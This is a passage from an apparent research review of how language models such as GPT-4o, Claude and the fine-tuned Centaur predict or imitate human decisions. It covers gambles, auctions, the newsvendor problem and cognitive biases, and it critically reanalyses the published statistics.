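These correlations can be converted to percentages because two yes-or-no variables that are each split evenly and have a correlation of r agree in (1 + r)/2 of cases. GPT-4o therefore predicted the higher-value gamble in about 97% of problems. The published figures for people fit the same formula, which suggests that the researchers summarized the human answers to each problem as the majority choice. If so, the majority chose the higher-value gamble in about 74% of problems.

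The correlation of 0.61 between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices seems to be based on the actual rates at which people chose each gamble. It doesn't show that GPT-4o has much insight into people, because GPT-4o named the higher-value gamble almost every time, and a rule that always named it would have scored about the same.

The step-by-step predictions were also far too extreme. On a random sample of 1,000 problems, the answers did not vary between runs, so the researchers ran each problem only once. In effect, the models predicted that everybody would make the same choice. If 60% of people choose gamble A, a prediction of 100% has a squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.01 for a prediction of 50%. The published figures imply that the human choice rates have a standard deviation of about 0.22, so a rule that answered 50% every time would have an average squared error of about 0.05.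 No model had an average squared error below 0.09 in any of the three tasks.

Asking for the percentage of people who would choose each gamble helped only a little. GPT-4o's step-by-step estimates still correlated at 0.85 with the higher-value option, and their mean squared error was 0.13.

### The effect of the prompt

The wording of the prompt may explain some of this. The prompt described people as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A model that then reasons step by step will naturally calculate expected values. In the task where models chose for themselves, they were following the instructions when they picked the gamble with the higher expected value.

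The payment rule is another complication, because some choices that count as departures from rationality may have been sensible responses to it. According to the prompt, participants received a bonus of 10% of what their gamble paid, or nothing if it lost money. Suppose one option is a sure $5 and the other is an even chance of winning or losing $20. The sure $5 has the higher expected value. But it earns a bonus of only $0.50, while the gamble earns $1 on average, so a participant who wanted the largest average bonus should gamble.

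GPT-4o's step-by-step predictions unexpectedly matched people's choices better when the prompt described the chooser as a monkey rather than a person. Describing the chooser as a man or woman of a certain age hardly changed the predictions, and their correlation with people's choices stayed between 0.53 and 0.55. Describing a monkey made the predictions follow expected value less closely and raised the correlation to 0.63. GPT-4o could therefore predict less rational behaviour.

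### Newer models

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on a task close to the percentage task. In it, 45 models predicted how groups of people would answer the questions in 20 data sets, including choices13k. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than giving every answer the same probability. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 overall. Models did worse on the choices13k gambles than on ordinary survey questions.

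More reasoning did not generally help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall score fell slightly, to 39.5, when it could reason at length before answering, and GPT-4.1's fell from 34.6 to 33.1, while OpenAI's o4-mini gained about one point. Hu and colleagues suspect that reasoning makes the predictions too rational to match people, who often rely on rules of thumb. The scores combine all 20 data sets, so they are only indirect evidence about gambles.

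Some newer models also follow expected value when they choose for themselves. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 Americans. The choices of three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximises expected value. The correlation was below 0.5 for leading models built mainly for conversation, and 0.14 for people. No leading model chose very much as people did. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42 between its choices and people's.

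The human figure is low partly because of the choice of gambles. There were only three basic pairs, and Ge and colleagues think this selection emphasised people's departures from expected value. The comparison between models is more informative. Versions of open models trained for mathematical reasoning were much closer to expected value than their conversational versions, and usually slightly less human-like. But larger open models tended to be closer than smaller ones to both people and expected value.

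The researchers sometimes showed the models a list of past results, such as 15 payouts of $100 and 5 of $0, instead of stating the probabilities. This made all the leading models more human-like and less likely to follow expected value. The change was large for conversational models and mostly modest for reasoning models.

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5-nano, like GPT-5.2, nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value. Each took at least 96.9% of the gambles whose expected value was above the sure amount and at most 8.6% of those whose expected value was below it. When the two were equal, all three usually showed some caution by declining the gamble.

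In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini predicted survey participants' choices between lotteries, given their age, gender, education and income. Both models predicted more caution than people showed, though o1-mini was closer. This mistake differs from predicting that people follow expected value, which would make them neither cautious nor bold.

Step-by-step reasoning also does not have to end in a calculation of expected value. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes models trained to write out their reasoning before predicting the choices in choices13k. Their reasoning came to mention human tendencies such as anchoring, framing and dislike of uncertainty. The models in Liu and colleagues' experiment had no such training, and may have calculated expected value because it was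 the most obvious way to reason about a problem full of numbers.

Expected value is also easy to calculate in a gamble with stated payoffs and probabilities. Everyday choices rarely come with such numbers, and current models are less consistent when making them. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium versions of products. The models chose the premium version far more often when the purchase was described as a treat than when it was described as routine. They also chose it 36% more often when the buyer paid with a gift card rather than from a checking account, even though the buyer kept any unspent balance in both cases. Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce these effects and sometimes increased them.

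The models' choices shifted in the same direction as people's. But according to the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, people who think of a purchase as a treat care less about price and more about quality, and only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both changes. A model can therefore reproduce the direction of a human bias without responding to price and quality as people do.

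### Inferring what people like

Liu and colleagues' second experiment reversed the task by showing the models what somebody had chosen and asking them to infer what that person liked. It followed *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017), in which 85 students saw 47 choices, between bags of candy for one group and between sets of electric shocks for the other. Every chosen option included an item X, and the students ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked X or, for shocks, could tolerate it.

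Jern and colleagues explained the rankings with a rule for how people choose. The utility U of an option is the sum of the utilities of the items in it, and the probability of choosing option j out of n options is

P(choose j) = exp(Uⱼ) / (exp(U₁) + … + exp(Uₙ))

where exp(U) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power U. Under this rule, people are more likely to choose options they like better, but they are not certain to. Someone who values candy X at 2 and candy A at 1 chooses X over A 73% of the time.

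An observer can work backwards from a choice with Bayes' rule:

P(utilities given the choice) ∝ P(choice given the utilities) × P(utilities)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer starts with a belief about what the person likes, then gives more weight to the preferences that would have made the observed choice likely.

For example, suppose each candy has a 40% chance of being worth 2 to the person and a 60% chance of being worth 1. If X is worth 2, the person chooses it over A with probability 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.73, or 0.64. If X is worth 1, the probability is 0.4 × 0.27 + 0.6 × 0.50, or 0.41. After seeing the person choose X, the observer should put the chance that X is worth 2 at

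0.4 × 0.64 / (0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.41) = 0.51

The choice has raised the probability from 40% to 51%. If the person had also passed over a third candy, B, it would have risen to 56%, because they would have chosen X over more alternatives. If they had instead chosen a bag with both A and X over a bag with only B, it would have risen only to 45%, because they might have wanted A or simply more candy.

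For candy, the rankings from this method had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' rankings. For shocks, the correlation was 0.90 or 0.93, depending on how the researchers compared the inferred utilities.

GPT-4-Turbo could not rank 47 choices at once, so Liu and colleagues gave the models all 1,081 possible pairs and built the rankings from their answers. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's for candy and 0.87 for shocks. Without it, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.51. For shocks, GPT-4o's rankings were closer to people's than to the rational method's (a correlation of at most 0.74), so GPT-4o may have learned some patterns of human inference that the method leaves out.

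### Human expectations and human behaviour

GPT-4o judged other people's choices much as people do, but it was poor at predicting what people choose. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people expecting others to be more rational than they really are. A model that shares this expectation will agree with human observers but mispredict the choices of the people they observe.

Suppose 80% of people take a sure amount instead of a gamble with a higher expected value, but human observers guess that only 60% do. A model that predicts 60% matches the observers' guess but underestimates the actual share by 20 percentage points.

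This is a problem for researchers who ask human raters whether a simulated person is realistic. The raters compare the simulation with what they expect people to do, so they may judge an overly rational model to be human-like. Researchers can detect this error only by comparing the simulation with records of what people chose.

The strength of this explanation depends on what people expect of others, and the candy experiment is limited evidence about that. Liu and colleagues write that people treat others as almost perfectly rational. But in another experiment by Jern and colleagues, 30 participants took a repeated choice as stronger evidence of a preference than a single one. If they had thought that people always choose what they like best, they would have learned nothing new from the repeats. The candy choices also involved no probabilities, so an observer could expect people to pick their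 favourite candy and still expect them to turn down a good gamble.

*Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others' Preferences Under Risk* (Faro and Rottenstreich, 2006) reports four studies in which people predicted that others' choices would be closer to risk neutrality (choosing by expected value) than they were. People underestimated both how cautious and how bold others would be. GPT-4o made the same kind of error on the choices13k dataset.

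An older result fits less well. Hsee and Weber (1997) found that people predicted others would take more risks than they would themselves, for both gains and losses. People tend to gamble too much to avoid losses, so for losses these predictions would usually be further from expected value than their own choices. The effect disappeared when participants had a vivid idea of the person whose choice they were predicting. The standard prompts in the choices13k experiment described only "a person", so the model's task was more like predicting a stranger's choices.

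Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human predictions for the gambles they used, so we can't tell whether people would have made GPT-4o's error to the same degree. People probably wouldn't have predicted the higher-value gamble 97% of the time, since the participants in Faro and Rottenstreich's studies still expected some caution and some boldness from others.

*Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) makes the missing comparison for health behaviour by having both models and human raters predict what people described in short scenarios would do. The models did about as well as the raters, but both sets of predictions differed from real behaviour. Similarly, HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that models overestimated their human opponents in a number-guessing game. The models included GPT-4o and Claude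 Sonnet 4, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

Liu and colleagues also caution that abstract gambles may be a poor guide to real decisions, that the participants may not represent people in general, and that models are sensitive to the wording of prompts. Because the choices13k data contain no personal details, the researchers could not test whether realistic descriptions of the participants would improve the predictions.

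### Separate models for separate aims

Because people's expectations differ from their behaviour, Liu and colleagues argue that developers should train a separate model to match each. Developers should remove human tendencies, such as accepting a worse decision to save effort, from the model that matches expectations but keep them in the model that simulates people.

Behaving as users expect makes an assistant easier to work with but makes a simulation misleading. An adviser also needs to be right, and matching human expectations does not guarantee that. If people expect others to be somewhat inconsistent, a model that fits their expectations perfectly will be somewhat inconsistent too. Developers therefore have to treat rational consistency as a third aim and measure it separately.

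Liu and colleagues also suggest which kind of training might serve each aim. Supervised fine-tuning on good written answers may bring a model closer to human behaviour by teaching it to imitate the people who wrote them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback may bring a model closer to human expectations, because raters may prefer what they expect from an assistant.

They did not test this hypothesis, and part of their argument counts against it. They point out that editors remove mistakes and bad reasoning from much of the text used in training, so models may learn an inaccurate picture of how people behave. The same could be true of the polished answers used for supervised fine-tuning. Writing carefully about a decision also differs from making one, so imitating good writers may not teach a model to choose between gambles as they would.

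Testing the hypothesis would require comparing the same model before and after each stage of training. Liu and colleagues used five models that had all been through post-training, so their results cannot show which stage, if any, made the predictions too rational. They also did not test whether one model could serve both aims with different prompts, although describing the chooser as a monkey improved the predictions, which suggests that prompts can make some difference.

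## Showing models human decisions in the prompt

The prompts in the gambling experiments described a choice but didn't include anyone's earlier choices. Researchers can add a person's earlier choices as in-context examples and ask the model to continue the record. The same model can then simulate different people, depending on whose choices are in the prompt.

Feng and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model simulated 40 participants in an auction and in an inventory problem. Both tasks have a known best strategy, so the researchers could compare the models with theory as well as with people.

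### The auction experiment

In the auction, the participant sells one item in each of 60 rounds. They see how many computerised buyers there are (1, 4, 7 or 10), then set a reserve price, the lowest price they will accept, from 0 to 100. Bidding rises until one buyer is left. The seller receives the amount at which the last rival dropped out or the reserve price, whichever is higher, but receives nothing if no buyer will pay the reserve price. With a reserve price of 40 and two buyers willing to pay 60 and 30, the seller gets 40.

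In the default condition, the models received the same instructions as the human participants, a real participant's age, gender, race and field of study, and the results of every round so far. The researchers also tried two interventions. In one, they told the model it was risk-seeking or risk-averse. In the other, they gave it the first 30 rounds of one person's record, with prices, profits and buyers' valuations, and asked it to fill in the remaining 30.

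The prompt included the human record and one of three tasks. The first was to copy the person's strategy as closely as possible. The second was to maximise profit, using the record as a reference. The third was the same as the second, but the model was also told that, according to theory, the same reserve price is best regardless of the number of buyers.

The table shows the default results. Entropy measures how varied the prices were. It is 0 bits if every price is the same, 1 bit if the prices split evenly between two values, and 2 bits if they split evenly between four.

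| | Average reserve price | Standard deviation | Highest price | Entropy (bits) | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.2 | 100 | 5.08 | 32.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.4 | 75 | 2.92 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 7.6 | 60 | 2.96 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 80 | 1.43 | 33.0 |

The models varied much less than people did, even though each simulated participant had a different profile. Prices from three runs of the experiment had correlations above 0.99 with each other. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens, made little difference.

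Feng and colleagues describe the default behaviour as rational and profit-maximising, but the numbers don't support this well. They mention two distributions of buyers' valuations, and both the sample in the instructions and the average profits match the one with an average of 25. In that distribution, the probability that a buyer will pay at least r is 1 − (r/100)^(1/3). A seller facing one buyer therefore expects to earn

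r × (1 − (r/100)^(1/3))

which is highest when r is about 42. The same price is best with more buyers, because the reserve price only affects the result when at most one buyer is willing to pay it.

All three models set much lower prices than this on average. With a single buyer, GPT-4o's average was 2. A seller who always asked for 2 in that case would earn about 1.5 per round, compared with 10.5 at the best price. Over all rounds, a seller who always set 42 would expect to earn about 38 per round, and one who set no reserve price would expect about 33, roughly what GPT-4o earned. The models were more regular than people and earned slightly more, but were not close to optimal.

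They also broke the rule that the number of buyers should not matter. All three raised their prices when the number of buyers went from one to four, and their prices then levelled off between 20 and 26. People kept raising their prices, to nearly 40 with ten buyers.

### What the interventions changed

Telling the models to seek risk raised their reserve prices, but telling them to avoid it changed little, which suggests that they were cautious by default. Under either instruction, the 40 simulated participants responded similarly to one another, so the instruction shifted the group without making its members differ as people do. In the published abstract, Feng and colleagues add that the risk instructions made the models more human-like but also caused "complex irregularities".

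The human records had a larger effect. The researchers compared each model's prices in rounds 31 to 60 with those of the person it was imitating. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 80% of a model's prices are 20 or lower but only 30% of the person's are, the distance is at least 0.5. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

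| Condition | Average distance from the matched person |
|---|---|
| Default | 0.62 |
| Copy the person | 0.31 |
| Maximise profit, with the person's record as a reference | 0.40 |
| Maximise profit, with the record and a note on theory | 0.40 |

Copying halved the distance, to 0.31. That is smaller than it looks, because two random samples of 30 prices from the same distribution can easily be 0.2 apart. Copying also roughly doubled the entropy of each simulated participant's prices, but the default entropy was rarely above 1.2 bits, while three quarters of the people were above 2 bits and some were above 4.

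These measures are weak evidence about adaptation over time, because both ignore the order of the prices. A model that produced a person's exact prices in a random order would get a perfect score. The imitation prompts also required all 30 remaining prices in one answer, so the models could not react to new results as people did. However, according to the published abstract, the models varied too little from round to round under every intervention.

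Feng and colleagues did not measure the loss of rational consistency they warn about. One could measure it by checking whether a model's price depended more on the number of buyers when the model's prompt included a human record.

The best evidence for the warning is that the human record influenced the models even when the task was to maximise profit. The distance in the two profit-maximising conditions was 0.40, well below the default 0.62 and not significantly different from the 0.31 for copying. A shopping agent might likewise copy the mistakes in a customer's past purchases. However, the note on theory gave the models little help in resisting the human record's influence, since it stated only that a best price existed, not what it was or how to find it.

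Becoming more human-like also doesn't necessarily make a model less rational in this task. People's average price was closer to 42 than any model's, so a model that imitated them could improve its average but add harmful variation around it.

### The inventory problem

The second task is known as the newsvendor problem. A seller has to order stock before knowing the demand, and anything left over is worthless. Suppose each unit costs c and sells for p. Ordering one unit too few forgoes a profit of p − c, and ordering one too many wastes c. If F(q) is the probability that demand is too low to sell the qth unit, that unit is worth ordering as long as

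(1 − F(q)) × (p − c) > F(q) × c

The seller should keep adding units until the two sides are equal, which happens when

F(q) = (p − c) / p

*Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution* (Schweitzer and Cachon, 2000) reports the standard human experiment. Business students sold an imaginary product for 12 francs, and demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. When a unit cost 3 francs, the formula gives (12 − 3)/12, or 75%, so the best order was 225. The 150th unit sells about half the time, so ordering it adds 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 3 = 3 francs on average. The 225th sells about a quarter of the time and adds 0.25 × 9 − 0.75 × 3 = 0. When a unit cost 9 francs, the formula gives 25%, so the best order was 75.

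The students ordered 177 units on average at the low cost and 134 at the high cost. Both orders were too close to the average demand of about 150, an error known as the pull-to-center effect. It reduced expected profit by 5% at the low cost and 61% at the high cost.

Attitudes to risk do not easily explain this. A risk-averse seller would order less than the profit-maximising amount at both costs, and a risk-seeking one would order more at both. Schweitzer and Cachon suggest that people either start from average demand and adjust too little, or dislike ending up with an order far from actual demand.

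The students saw the results of every round, but their orders did not get closer to the best order over the 15 rounds at each cost. A second group, who had studied the problem in a course the year before, made the same error. *Replication Report for "Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem"* (Davis and Flicker, 2023) says that a repeat of the experiment at two universities in 2021 found the error again. More practice may help. *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, from Culverhouse College of Business, describes newer research by Deck, whose paper is titled "Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions".

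### Do models make the human error?

Feng and colleagues report that, by default, their models ordered close to the best quantity with little variation. Models that copied a human record ordered more like people. Models that saw the record but had to maximise profit made smaller errors and were less like people. This is the closest the study comes to showing a trade-off between human-likeness and good decisions, but it presents the results only as charts.

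The prompt also makes the comparison hard to interpret. The rounds that the model had to fill in included a field for "Demand & Pricing Info". If that field contained the actual demand, a model could have maximised profit by ordering that amount.

In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) reached a different conclusion about models' default behaviour. They gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B the same prices, costs and demand range that Schweitzer and Cachon gave their students, with no human decisions in the prompt. The models played 15 rounds at each cost, and the researchers repeated this ten times with different demand.

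| | Average order at a cost of 3 | Average order at a cost of 9 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 | 150 |
| Students, original experiment | 177 | 134 | 43 |
| Students, Cornell replication | 196 | 131 | 65 |
| Students, Texas replication | 178 | 135 | 43 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | 7 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 | −11 |

Liu, Chen and Zhong conclude that the models reproduced the human error and sometimes amplified it. At the high cost, GPT-4 ordered 100 units too many, 70% more than the human excess of 59.

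The last column suggests a different interpretation. People responded to the cost, but not enough. GPT-4 and GPT-4o hardly responded to it, and LLaMA-8B ordered more when the cost was higher. GPT-4o would have looked remarkably human-like if tested only at the low cost, where its average order was within one unit of the students'. But this seems to be a coincidence, because it ordered almost as much when the cost tripled. At the high cost, any order above about 150 loses money on average. All three models ordered more than that, while the students' average order would still make a small profit.

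GPT-4o did better when demand was skewed, with many low values and a few high ones. It ordered 166 and 139, and the best orders were 165 and 135.

The models also reacted more than people to the latest demand. Each round's demand is independent of the last, so a seller who knows the distribution has no reason to change the order after an unusually good or bad round. The students repeated their previous order 64% of the time and moved it towards the latest demand 25% of the time. When the high-cost rounds came first, GPT-4o moved its order towards the latest demand in 82.5% of cases after its smallest misses and in every case after its largest. The models varied their orders too much from round to round, the opposite of what Feng and colleagues found in their experiments.

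### Why the two studies disagree

| | Feng and colleagues | Liu, Chen and Zhong |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4, GPT-4o, LLaMA-8B |
| Default prompt in each round | Price and cost | Price, cost, demand range and the previous round's results |
| Answer | A number only | A number and written reasons |
| Main measures | Distance from people, variety of orders | Average error, reaction to the latest demand |

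GPT-4o took part in both studies, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the disagreement. Feedback is a more likely cause. The default inventory prompt that Feng and colleagues printed contains no results from earlier rounds, so their models could not adjust orders toward recent demand. Liu, Chen and Zhong gave their models the latest demand just before each decision. After one round of high demand, GPT-4o ordered 230 units when the best order was 75.

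The request for reasons may also have mattered. In the gambling experiments, step-by-step reasoning led models to calculate expected values. Here the prompt included an instruction to consider the costs of ordering too much and too little, and the models' explanations repeatedly used the word "balance". That could favour a middling order over a calculated one. Nobody has tested these possible causes by giving GPT-4o both prompts and changing one feature at a time.

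GPT-4o could do the calculation when the prompt included the formula. With demand between 901 and 1,200, the best orders were 1,125 at the lower cost and 975 at the higher cost, and GPT-4o ordered 1,126 and 976 on average. Students who had taken a course on the problem ordered 1,093 and 1,022 in the same setting. GPT-4 ordered 1,112 and 980, and sometimes worked out the right quantity, then changed it to reduce the risk of leftover stock. LLaMA-8B ordered about 1,000 at both costs.

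Liu, Chen and Zhong conclude that the biases come from the models' architecture, not from gaps in their knowledge, because the biases persist when the prompt provides the formula. But GPT-4o's errors almost disappeared with the formula, which contradicts this conclusion. Liu, Chen and Zhong also describe a "paradox of intelligence", in which GPT-4 is more sophisticated than GPT-4o but less rational. But without the formula, the two models made nearly the same errors in the main experiment.

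### Imitating people in conversation

Some studies give models a person's conversation instead of their past decisions. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people chat with a bot before making one of six decisions. The chat was either simple, with yes-or-no questions about things like music, or complex, with sums to do and details to remember.

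Three decisions tested framing, for example by giving the distance to a restaurant in miles or in minutes. The others tested status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an option because it is the current one. After a simple chat, 70% of people chose College A when told they already worked there, compared with 53% when told they worked at College B. This preference can be rational, since moving takes money and effort, but the size of the effect in people is still a benchmark for the models.

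Each model then took the role of each of the same participants. Its prompt contained the person's demographic details, the chat up to the decision and one of three role instructions. The first described the model only as a participant in a study. The second was to answer as naturally as a person would in everyday life, and the third was to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases. None of the prompts included earlier biased choices by the same person.

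The table shows the size of each bias after a simple chat, measured by Cohen's h, which compares two percentages. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A value of 2.78 is about as large as a change from 3% to 100%.

| Decision | People | GPT-4.1, told it is a participant | GPT-4.1, told to answer naturally | GPT-4.1, told to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choice (framing) | 0.21 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.69 |
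| Restaurant (framing) | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
| Bus or car (framing) | 0.23 | 2.22 | 2.09 | 0.35 |
| Budget (status quo) | 0.78 | 1.50 | 0.99 | 2.78 |
| Investment (status quo) | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2.77 |
| College job (status quo) | 0.46 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.19 |

*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), by the same researchers, covers the 1,100 people in the status quo experiments and reports that the models reproduced human biases "with precision", meaning that they matched people on whether a statistically significant bias was present. With either of the first two instructions, GPT-4.1 did this in all six combinations of status quo decision and chat. But after a simple chat, the size of its bias for the college job was about six times the human one.

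Including the framing decisions, there were twelve combinations, and people showed a significant bias in six. GPT-4.1 matched people on whether there was a significant bias in nine combinations with either of the first two instructions, and in seven when told to be biased. A rule that always predicted a bias would have matched six. All of GPT-4.1's mistakes were biases that people did not significantly show.

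Part of the exaggeration may come from the temperature, which the researchers set to 0 so that the models would always give their most probable answer. Suppose a model gives College A a probability of 55% when it is the current job and 45% when it is not. Sampling answers according to these probabilities would shift the share choosing College A by 10 percentage points, while always taking the most probable answer would shift it from 0% to 100%. Sampling many answers, or reading the probabilities directly, would show how much of the bias results from this setting.

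Newer models did not match people better. GPT-5 was right in four of the twelve combinations when told it was a participant, five when told to answer naturally, and eight when told to be biased. GPT-4.1-mini did best, with ten under the simplest instruction.

The complex chat made people more susceptible to two of the framing effects. For the choice between bus and car, the effect on people rose from 0.23 to 0.57. The effect on GPT-4.1 fell from 2.22 to 1.98 under the simplest instruction, and rose only when the prompt told the model to be biased.

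The models were also limited in how well they could simulate individuals. Adding the chat raised GPT-4.1's accuracy in predicting each person's choice from 47% to 63% for the bus or car decision and from 62% to 76% for the investment, but did not help with the other four decisions. When Pilli and Nallur replaced what the participants had said with random text, accuracy hardly changed, so GPT-4.1 seems to have responded to the bot's side of the chat rather than to anything the person revealed. It also showed biases without any participant data, when the prompt contained only the decision.

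This may be because a few answers about music are little help in predicting how someone will choose between jobs. In the auction, where the prompt contained 30 of a person's decisions in the same task, the models' decisions did move closer to that person's.

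## Centaur, a model fine-tuned on ten million human choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata et al., 2025) introduces Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million human decisions. Fine-tuning can use far more decisions than fit in a prompt, and its effects last beyond a single conversation. Centaur is the most direct test so far of whether a model loses other abilities when it learns from human behaviour.

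### Building Centaur

The researchers first assembled Psych-101, a data set of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. They picked experiments that had public trial-by-trial data and could be turned into text without losing much information, then wrote the text version of each one by hand. Each record covers one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw, each choice and any feedback. Special marks enclose the choices.

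The experiments include slot machine games, memory tests, category learning and gambles. In one of the paper's sample records, a participant chooses a sure 3 points over an 80% chance of 4. This is the first choice from Kahneman and Tversky's pair, with points instead of pounds.

The researchers started from the base model Llama 3.1 70B, kept its weights fixed and added low-rank adapters. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input X by large matrices of weights. With an adapter, the output of one such step is

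Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

where W is the original matrix and α sets the strength of the adapter. L₁ has only 8 columns and L₂ has only 8 rows, so they contain few numbers. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together contain about 131,000. Training changed only these small matrices, which added 0.15% to the number of weights in the model.

The training loss was the negative log-likelihood of the human responses, with all other tokens excluded. Responses make up only about 4% of the text, so a loss over every token would mostly have taught the model to predict the experimenters' wording. The model went through the data once, which took about five days on a single graphics processor. Longer training led to overfitting, where the model learned details of the training records that did not help with new ones.

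This loss treats good and bad choices alike, so training rewarded the model for predicting any mistakes participants made.

### How well Centaur predicts people

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. The average negative log-likelihood was 0.58 for the base Llama model and 0.44 for Centaur, equivalent to giving each choice participants made a probability of 56% and 64%, respectively. Centaur fit the data better than Llama in every experiment. Versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for following instructions, role-play or reasoning fit no better than the base model, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the gain.

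Centaur also beat cognitive models, which are formulas psychologists design for particular tasks, in all but one of the experiments where the researchers had such a model. The cognitive models scored 0.56 on average. This comparison favoured Centaur because the researchers fitted each cognitive model with one set of parameters for all the participants. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that psychologists usually fit these models to each person separately.

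Centaur also uses a person's earlier choices in a session to predict later ones. On the choices13k gambles, it did better than the estimated noise ceiling, which is the best possible score by standard estimates, given how much people's answers vary. Without the earlier choices, it only matched the cognitive models and got about halfway to the ceiling. Much of its advantage on gambles therefore seems to come from information about the individual person rather than from a better general theory of how people gamble.

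The researchers then tried experiments that were not in the training data.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The first test used the two-step task, in which people choose a vehicle, arrive at one of two places and make a second choice there to win a reward. The test replaced the spaceships in the training version with magic carpets. The second test added a third option to a game that had two in the training data, although other games in that data had more than three.

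The third test used questions based on the Law School Admission Test, a kind of problem that the researchers had deliberately left out of Psych-101. Centaur's improvement over Llama was statistically clear, but its predictions were still poor. Its score was equivalent to giving each actual response a probability of 19%, compared with 15% for Llama.

Centaur also predicted people's behavior better than Llama did in five of six further experiments, on subjects such as moral dilemmas and economic games. In the sixth, which involved a long sequence of decisions, the difference was not statistically significant. A smaller version called Minitaur, which the researchers built from Llama 3.1 8B in the same way, was less reliable outside its training data.

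In their 2026 paper on post-training, Binz and colleagues evaluated Centaur on more tasks that were not in its training data, taken from Psych-201, a larger successor to Psych-101. The fit improved by an average Cohen's d of 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and 0.28 is usually considered small. The likely range is roughly 0.1 to 0.5, so the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

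*Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies, one of them on moral judgements, in which Centaur differed systematically from human data.

### What the training cost

Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with Llama on metabench, a shortened collection of standard benchmarks for knowledge and reasoning. Centaur should do worse than Llama if learning from human choices makes a model worse at other things. The table shows z-scores, which are the differences between the two models' scores divided by their standard errors. A negative z-score means Centaur did worse, and z-scores between about −2 and 2 are not statistically significant.

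| Benchmark | What it tests | z |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | −0.13 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | −0.53 |
| HellaSwag | Sensible continuations of everyday descriptions | 0.00 |
| MMLU | Knowledge of academic and professional subjects | 0.00 |
| Winogrande | What a pronoun refers to | −0.56 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 2.31 |

The most surprising result is on TruthfulQA, whose questions have false answers that many people believe. Centaur gave fewer of those answers, although training a model to copy people might be expected to make it give more. The evidence for an improvement is modest, though, because the p-value of 0.021 would not be significant after a standard correction for running six tests.

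The researchers also used CogBench, a set of seven psychology experiments that measures how well a model performs and how it behaves. Centaur outperformed Llama on all six performance measures. Three of these gains, in reasoning about probabilities and in two slot machine games, were statistically significant.

Centaur also moved closer to people on all ten measures of behaviour. The change was significant for five:

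- the weight given to prior probabilities
- random exploration
- how well confidence tracks accuracy
- the use of a model of the task when planning
- impatience for rewards

For the other five, including risk-taking and optimism, the changes could be due to chance. The tests were also one-sided, which makes it easier to find a significant change in the expected direction. Psych-101 includes versions of several CogBench tasks, so part of this improvement comes from training on similar tasks.

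Still, human-likeness and performance rose together. Copying people lowers a model's performance only where people do worse than the model. If the base model plays a slot machine game badly and most people play it sensibly, training the model to imitate them improves its play.

### Is Centaur consistent?

None of these benchmarks tests rational consistency. Metabench scores each question separately against an answer key, so it cannot test whether two preferences are consistent with each other when neither has a right answer. CogBench measures how impatient or willing to take risks a model is, but neither trait shows whether its choices are consistent.

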